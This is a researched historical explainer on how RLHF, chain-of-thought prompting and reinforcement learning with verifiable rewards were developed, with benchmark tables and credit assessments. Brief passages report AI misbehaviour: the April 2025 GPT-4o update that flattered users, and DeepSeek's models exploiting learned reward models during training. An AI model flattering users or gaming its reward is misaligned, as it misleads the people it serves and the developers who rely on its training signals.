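Developers now combine these methods. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, using instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The K2 Team's work in 2026 relied even more on automatic scoring. Developers still need preferences to judge qualities that no automatic check can settle, such as whether a reply is tactful or an essay is worth reading.

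Models trained on human feedback can still learn what people approve of when that is not quite what their developers want, as happened with the copied summaries of 2019. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

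### Who did which part

Learning a reward model from human feedback has a clear early source in work at UT Austin in 2008, and the loop of comparing, learning and improving has one in work in Paris in 2011. OpenAI and DeepMind together gave the first convincing demonstration with deep networks. OpenAI then demonstrated the method on text, while Böhm and colleagues were working on summaries at the same time. OpenAI also scaled the method up to 175 billion parameters and put full RLHF into a widely used product, though its earlier commercial models used a simpler form of human feedback. OpenAI's 2022 statement that it had "helped pioneer" RLHF is fair.

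## Where did chain-of-thought prompting come from?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user words the prompt so that the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Large models then get many more multi-step problems right. Unlike RLHF, the technique does not change the model's parameters.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates chain-of-thought prompting with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The prompt starts with a solved problem about tennis balls to show the model what an answer looks like. When the solved problem gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When it also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

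### Why written steps help

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next token, however hard the question is. If the model writes the answer first, it has to solve the whole problem within that limit. Writing 30 tokens of working before the answer gives it 30 more passes through the layers.

The steps also store intermediate results. The essayist Gwern suggests in *NN Inner Monologue* that transformers use their own output as working memory because they lack the hidden state of a recurrent network. Once the model has written that 3 apples are left, it can look up the 3 through attention when it does the next sum.

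Gwern also calculates that if a model gets each of a problem's n steps right with probability P, it gets them all right with probability Pⁿ. Splitting a problem into easier steps raises P, and a small increase in P makes a big difference. With five steps, raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of getting them all right from 59% to 95%. A small model may make too many mistakes at each step to benefit.

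Wei and colleagues tested why writing out steps helps by giving school mathematics problems to LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems without steps and 14.3% with them. It solved 6.4% when it wrote only a row of dots before the answer, so extra computation alone did not help. However, the row was only as long as the equation for the problem, which is shorter than a full written solution. LaMDA solved 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer, which suggests that the steps have to come first for the model to use them.

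### Training on written solutions

Researchers first got models to write steps by training them on worked solutions. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, did this for algebra in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). A system given only questions and answers has to infer which operations connect them, so the researchers built a dataset of 100,000 samples that included rationales, which explain in words and formulas how to reach the answer in small steps. Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering natural-language rationales for mathematical word problems, though earlier research on teaching networks to run computer programs had used intermediate steps.

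In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with written solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the solutions, and it solved 33% of the test problems. They raised this to 55% by adding a verifier, a second model that scores several attempted solutions so the system can choose the highest-scoring one. GSM8K became the standard test for later work.

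In *Show Your Work* (December 2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues from Google and MIT trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". They applied it to tasks ranging from long addition to running computer programs, where the model writes down the result of each line before going on to the next. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that the team also tried scratchpads with examples in the prompt, so the method wasn't limited to training. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought because a scratchpad is an explicit workspace for storing and reusing results. The difference is mainly in format, since a model can reread its earlier tokens in either case.

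### What players found in 2020

Meanwhile, GPT-3 users had found that they could get the model to write out intermediate steps without training it to. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model got most simple multiplication problems wrong when asked directly, but players could often get a correct answer by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

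*you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on LessWrong, describes a related experiment in AI Dungeon. A user got GPT-3 to propose a two-step method for adding a list of numbers, then ran two copies of the game, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep a running total. This worked, but GPT-3 struggled with large sums. The user also had to divide up the task and retry when no answer came, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting the model writes out the whole solution by itself.

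In 2026, The Atlantic brought the story to a wider public in an article by Reisner. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists it as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

Gwern is not a neutral witness, having publicized the discovery at the time, and "NN Inner Monologue" includes material written years later. But a 2021 academic paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell confirms that people knew of the trick before Google published on it. They described getting GPT-3 to work through an arithmetic problem by adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure how often this worked.

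### Google Brain's experiments

Wei and colleagues, all at Google Brain, combined written solutions with prompting, without any fine-tuning. They wrote eight solved problems with steps and put them before each new question. They used the same eight for four sets of arithmetic problems. For the fifth set, AQuA, which comes from the 2017 DeepMind and Oxford work, they used four solved problems from AQuA itself. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with steps.

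| Test | UL2, 20 billion parameters | LaMDA, 137 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Codex, size undisclosed | PaLM, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1 → 4.4 | 6.5 → 14.3 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
| SVAMP | 10.1 → 12.5 | 29.5 → 37.5 | 65.7 → 68.9 | 69.9 → 76.4 | 69.4 → 79.0 |
| ASDiv | 16.0 → 16.9 | 40.1 → 46.6 | 70.3 → 71.3 | 74.0 → 80.4 | 72.1 → 73.9 |
| AQuA | 20.5 → 23.6 | 25.5 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 35.8 | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 |
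| MAWPS | 16.6 → 19.1 | 43.2 → 57.9 | 72.7 → 87.1 | 78.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 93.3 |

The paper emphasized that Google's PaLM beat OpenAI's 55% on GSM8K without any special training. But OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, scored even higher. The GPT-3 in the table is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that take several steps. On single-step math word problems in the MAWPS benchmark, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. On multi-step problems, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

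Small models gained nothing on GSM8K, and most did worse.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Without steps (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues wrote that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but their own results don't quite fit, because it tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score. They acknowledge that larger models usually also get more training compute, so parameter count may not be the whole explanation.

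The researchers also tested the method on commonsense questions. When the examples in the prompt included reasoning steps, PaLM's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two percentage points and GPT-3 lost six. Another test required the models to join the last letters of the words in a name. The prompt contained only two-word examples, but PaLM solved 63% of four-word names when those examples included reasoning steps, and failed on four-word names when they didn't.

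The wording of the examples mattered less than one might expect. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, compared with 14.3% with the originals. The differences were larger on other tasks.

The team also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions, and nearly all of them were sound. One exception was its solution to a word problem in which a third of 36 penguins went swimming and another third went into a cave. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and correctly answered that 12 were left, but it never did the subtraction. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was really reasoning.

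### Taking a vote

Wei and colleagues had always taken the model's most probable next token. In March 2022, Xuezhi Wang and others at Google proposed self-consistency, in which the model writes many solutions to the same problem, choosing its tokens partly at random, and the program takes the most common final answer. If six of ten solutions to the apple problem give 9, two give 27 and the others give different numbers, the program answers 9. This works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Self-consistency raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%, but it requires generating many solutions to each problem.

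### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model write out its reasoning. They then fed that text back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer. Most of the team was at the University of Tokyo and at least one author was at Google Brain, so both organizations get credit.

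They ran 17 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. The table gives the results for text-davinci-002 on all 12 tests.

| Test | Without the sentence (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQuA | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq (easier arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub (easier arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
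| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps) | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Tracking four coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |

Two of these gains are misleading. StrategyQA and the coin test have yes-or-no answers, so a score near 13% is far worse than guessing and probably reflects trouble with the answer format. When Kojima and colleagues used a plainer phrase to get the answer, the model scored 54.3% on StrategyQA without the sentence and 52.3% with it, so the gain disappeared. On the coin test, the gain shrank, with scores of 53.8% without the sentence and 87.8% with it.

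The arithmetic results hold up better. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, and to 70.1% with self-consistency. Examples with steps still worked better than the sentence alone. On the same benchmark, text-davinci-002 scored 48.7% with such examples, but only 15.6% with eight examples that left out the steps. As in Google's experiments, small models gained little.

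Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, at 78.7%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than using no phrase. The sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had described a year earlier, without showing how well it worked, scored 72.2%.

These scores are now of historical interest. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

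### What Google's paper added

Gwern describes the academic work as a series of rediscoveries, which is fair as far as the basic trick goes. Wei and colleagues discuss the DeepMind, OpenAI and scratchpad papers as forerunners, but not the players of 2020. Their paper also shares a co-author, Maarten Bosma, with the scratchpad paper.

Wei and colleagues' paper gave the method a name that other researchers adopted. More importantly, it reported controlled tests. A player's transcript shows that GPT-3 can solve a problem, but not how often it does or whether it needed the steps. Wei and colleagues gave the same models the same questions with and without the steps. They ruled out some simpler explanations by replacing the steps with dots and by putting the answer before the steps. They also measured the effect of model size across several families of models. GPT-3's users had noticed that GPT-2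 couldn't solve problems this way, but they had no comparable series of models to test.

### Credit for chain of thought

The idea of having a network reach an answer by explaining its steps in words goes back to DeepMind and Oxford in 2017. In 2020, GPT-3 users found that a prompt could be enough to make a model do this. Google and MIT showed that models could write out intermediate steps in "scratchpads", and Google Brain first convincingly demonstrated prompting for such steps across many tasks. Google also applied the method to models with up to 540 billion parameters, while OpenAI contributed the main benchmark and some of the models.

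Credit for deploying chain-of-thought prompting is harder to assign, because anyone with access to a model can use a prompting method without its developer's help. If using the method counts as deploying it, the AI Dungeon players were among the first to do so. Developers later trained models to work in steps without being prompted to. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained on automatically checkable rewards learn to break problems into steps on their own.

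## Who first trained models to reason by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at reasoning, while a prompt only gets it to write its reasoning out. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. No one has to write or judge worked solutions. OpenAI made the method famous with its o1 model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a training recipe in January 2025, but most of the method's components are older.

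### How the training works

In the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, simple rules determine the reward. The model puts its final answer to a math problem in a set format, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, a program runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

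DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and scores each solution against the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the solution's "advantage". Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solution and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

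If three of the four are right, each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.6 and the wrong one gets −1.7, so the rarer outcome always has the larger effect. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The advantages go into the quantity that training maximizes:

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × drift

ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how much one round of training can gain from changing that probability. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a correct solution more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in RLHF.

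GRPO is a version of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains an extra model to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it takes a lot of memory. Prediction is also difficult when the reasoning is long, because later steps may overturn earlier ones. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore its lower use of computing resources, though as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, it often needs far more samples per question.

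### From board games to written reasoning

DeepMind's game-playing systems were the best-known precedent. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, with winning or losing as its only reward. A finished game has a definite winner, just as a math problem has a definite answer. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with members of the o1 team, describes combining language models with this kind of learning as a "holy grail" for many laboratories. A 2026 lecture from Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, also compares AlphaGo Zero, which was superhuman only when it searched through possible moves before playing, with reasoning models, which do better when they write more before answering.

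Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with no examples of human play, a language model starts with what it has learned from human writing. The first methods for language models used this knowledge.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was inspired by Expert Iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London developed for the board game Hex in 2017. In Expert Iteration, a slow search finds good moves, a fast network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. OpenAI researchers had already adapted it to proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google Research, wanted a method that worked on ordinary text.

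In the STaR paper, researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with about ten example questions that included written reasoning. The model then wrote reasoning and answers for thousands more. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained on that reasoning as if the model had never had the hint.

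GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA after training with STaR, compared with 60.0% after training to give answers directly and 36.6% with prompting alone. A model 30 times as large, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On sums of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of STaR, although at the start it had solved less than 1% of two-digit sums.

Zelikman and colleagues showed that this procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO also learns from them by making them less likely. STaR is still the clearest early example of a language model improving its written reasoning by practicing on questions with known answers. *SmolTulu* (2024) traces later work on verifiable rewards to STaR through TRICE (2023) and VinePPO (2024).

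### Grading the steps

Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, a model that guesses gets about a fifth of the questions right. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI therefore studied whether to grade each step instead.

In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared grading final answers with grading reasoning steps on grade-school math problems. Both methods led to about the same share of correct final answers, but grading the steps led to fewer correct answers based on faulty reasoning. The team also trained some models by reinforcement learning with the correctness of the final answer as the reward, almost two years before o1.

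In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to math problems. They used these labels to train a model that picks the best of many solutions, and it picked a correct one for 78% of a sample of MATH problems. They did not use this model to train the one that wrote the solutions. Step labels are expensive and unreliable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 20% of OpenAI's labels were wrong, even though trained people had made them.

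*DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, introduced GRPO. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions, and the model attempted each one 64 times. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The model also improved on Chinese school mathematics, which was not in the reinforcement learning data. But the rewards came from a learned reward model, as in RLHF, rather than directly from a checker. In a test on a smaller model, scoring each step worked better than scoring only the answer.

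Three of the lead authors also list Tsinghua or Peking University, but according to a note they did the work as interns at DeepSeek, so DeepSeek gets the credit. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song, in its author list, with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for math.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on September 12, 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems. o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that day, solved 44.6%, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83.3%.

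The announcement also included two charts showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the amount of computation o1 used to answer. Both charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. Laboratories now had evidence of a second way to improve models with more compute, besides larger pretraining runs.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the problems used to train o1. It also showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the raw text. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that had not been trained to look acceptable.

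Outsiders had to guess at the method. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and pointed to the 2023 work on grading steps. Some connection to that work is plausible, since Lightman was on the o1 team. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, instead argued that o1 used no explicit search and had learned through reinforcement learning to try out alternatives within its chain of thought. OpenAI said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and change its approach, which fits this account but doesn't show where the rewards came from.

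### Tülu 3 and the name

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington gave the method its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024). They used it as the last stage of training for versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, after instruction tuning and DPO. The rewards depended on whether the model's math answers were correct and whether it followed precise instructions, such as limits on length.

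The gains were modest. On the 405-billion-parameter version, which came out later, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%, but part of that increase only reversed a drop from 63.4% to 59.9% caused by DPO. The GSM8K score rose from 94.2% to 95.5%.

Lambert and colleagues called the method novel, which is too strong given STaR and DeepMind's experiments in 2022. Their larger contribution was to make it part of a complete recipe for a general-purpose model and to release the data and code. Later researchers also adopted their name for the method. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026), a study of automatically generated training problems, cites their work when it uses the name.

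### R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with R1-Zero, an experimental model built to test how well a model could learn to reason from checkable rewards alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and gave equally weighted rewards for following that format and for answering correctly.

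DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek set a very low penalty for drifting from a reference model and replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could end up very different from the model it started as.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt, or 86.7% with a majority vote. These figures come from the peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The first preprint gave 71.0% for a single attempt. Solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after about step 8,000. Around the same point, DeepSeek doubled the maximum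 solution length to 65,536 tokens and accuracy jumped, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit.

R1-Zero may have memorized AIME 2024 problems, because the competition took place before the July 2024 cutoff of its base model's training data. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged that this misses paraphrases. Stronger evidence against memorization is R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition held after the cutoff. The ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2% on it.

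R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It fine-tuned again on these and 200,000 other examples, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares the models. The o1 figures are for the December 2024 version, and DeepSeek took them from OpenAI's reports.

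| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (% of comparisons won) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | not given |

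Nearly all the gain on AIME came from the checkable rewards. The later stages mattered much more for general requests and programming. Software repair improved little, and DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning there because each test took so long to run.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model the method relied on.

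Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 within days of R1. Like R1's training, Kimi k1.5's rewarded correct final answers and used no model to predict rewards or grade steps. Moonshot reported a score of 77.5% on AIME. Two Chinese companies had arrived at similar methods about four months after o1.

### What OpenAI showed and what DeepSeek gave away

OpenAI was the first to show that reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning in a large model and keeps helping as compute grows. Other laboratories learned from OpenAI's o1 model that the approach was worth a large investment, but not how to carry it out. DeepSeek published the training formula, the rewards, the main settings and its model's weights. It also reported that learned reward models had failed at scale because the model in training found ways to exploit them. In one run, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while performance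 on programming problems fell.

Peer review of R1 made more of this public. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify what data it had used and to describe the model in less human terms. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". DeepSeek still did not release its training data or code, although the Tülu 3 team had released theirs.

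R1 also doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained o1. It shows only that a simple method can reach about the same scores.

### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. One way to test this is to measure pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 50% per attempt. That is a large improvement for a user who asks once, but even before this training, the model had a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts.

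In 2024 Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model's majority-vote accuracy but not its Pass@K, and they concluded that the training had probably not added fundamental abilities. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, reported the same for several newer models. With enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

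The algorithm gives a reason to expect this. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of containing a correct solution. Almost every group therefore has only zero rewards, and the model learns nothing from it. Zelikman and colleagues ran into the same limit in 2022, which is why their method, STaR, gave the model the answers to problems it had failed.

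But practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. In May 2025 Nvidia researchers reported that much longer training on more varied tasks, a method they called ProRL, let a small model solve problems that the original had failed in every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the results. It used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning added real ability when pretraining had left room to improve and the problems were just beyond what a model could reliably do.

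Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that leaked test questions and unequal testing conditions have inflated some of the reported gains.

DeepSeek believes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. The evidence supports this for short training runs but is weaker for long ones. The practical benefit of reinforcement learning is large in either case, because a correct solution that turns up once in hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it.

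### The method in late 2026

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is now an ordinary part of post-training, and researchers still build on GRPO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, applies it to models that use software tools while solving math problems, and drops the drift penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, so developers can predict the results of large runs from small ones, much as they do in pretraining.

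The main limit is still the supply of tasks that a program can check. One response is to break a judgment into a list of specific criteria, each with a positive or negative weight, and have another model decide which ones an answer meets. An answer that meets criteria worth 5, 3 and −4 points earns 4 points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these rewards "semi-verifiable" and reports that training works despite errors by the judging model. That is more encouraging than DeepSeek's experience with learned reward models, although a list of narrow questions is probably harder to exploit than a single overall score.

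### Credit at each stage

The idea of learning only from wins and losses came to language models from game-playing research, through DeepMind's systems and Expert Iteration at University College London. Stanford and Google first demonstrated a simplified form of it for written reasoning with STaR in 2022, and DeepMind used reinforcement learning on final answers later that year. OpenAI was the first known to scale up the approach and the first to deploy it widely, by putting o1-preview into ChatGPT.

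DeepSeek has the best claim to originating the version of this training that others can use. It invented GRPO and showed publicly that a large model can learn to reason at length without worked examples. Moonshot reached a similar result independently. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and published an open recipe.

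## Who supplied the optimizers, training software and data methods?

The six main innovations depend on many less famous parts. To train a model, developers need text, a way to split it into tokens, a procedure for adjusting the model's parameters, and software that uses thousands of chips efficiently. The big laboratories made some of these parts, and others came from universities, a nonprofit, a small company in Shenzhen and an independent researcher.

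### Text from the web

Most public training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. The pages are full of menus, advertisements and repeated text. In 2019 Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, published CCNet, a program for cleaning them. It deletes paragraphs that also appear on other pages, sorts pages by language, and measures each page's perplexity with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. A high score means the page reads unlike Wikipedia, so developers can drop it. Barnett traces the line-by-line removal of duplicates in Llama 3 to CCNet.

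Resemblance to Wikipedia is a crude measure of quality. In 2024 the DataComp-LM consortium, which included the University of Washington, Apple and the Toyota Research Institute, built a benchmark for comparing alternatives. It collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the model designs and training settings, so any difference in the results came from the choice of text. The best filter was a simple classifier that selected pages resembling popular Reddit explanations or answers to instructions.

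Hugging Face published FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text, in 2024. Its team tested each cleaning step by training small models on the resulting data. Removing duplicates within each of the 96 web snapshots worked better than removing them across all the snapshots together, which left mostly poor text in the older ones.

### Cutting text into tokens

Early neural translation systems, including Bahdanau's attention network, were held back by vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any others. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch of the University of Edinburgh solved this in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) by building words from smaller pieces. They adapted byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. Their version starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring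 pair into a new symbol. In their toy example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yield the pieces "low" and "er", which can form "lower", a word not among the original four.

The method improved translation by up to 1.1 BLEU into German and 1.3 into Russian, compared with looking up rare words in a dictionary. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use the method. Sennrich also co-wrote the 2019 paper on RMSNorm, a replacement for layer normalization that takes less computation.

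### Rotary position embedding

The 2017 transformer added a position signal to each token's vector. In *RoFormer* (2021), Su, Lu and four colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen rotated the queries and keys instead. Their method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens.

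If each position adds 10 degrees, the method turns tokens at positions 5 and 3 by 50 and 30 degrees, a difference of 20 degrees. Tokens at positions 105 and 103 turn by 1,050 and 1,030 degrees, which is the same difference. Different pairs of numbers turn at different speeds, so some pairs help distinguish close neighbors and others help distinguish distant tokens.

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use rotary embedding. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers. Jianlin Su, who was lead author on "RoFormer", later worked at Moonshot, according to PyPI's *Muon opimizer* page.

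### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes exactly the same attention formula as standard implementations but moves much less data. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 kilobytes of fast memory, but this memory transfers around 19 terabytes per second. Arithmetic had sped up more than memory, so many operations spent most of their time waiting for data.

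Standard attention writes the score for every pair of tokens to main memory, reads the scores back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads them back to average the values. For one GPT-2 head with 1,024 tokens, the score matrix has about a million entries, 16 times as many as the query matrix.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that never stores this table in main memory. The program loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, does all the steps there for a block of queries, and writes back only the output. Softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens, but a block contains only some of them, so the program keeps a running sum and rescales its earlier output whenever the sum grows.

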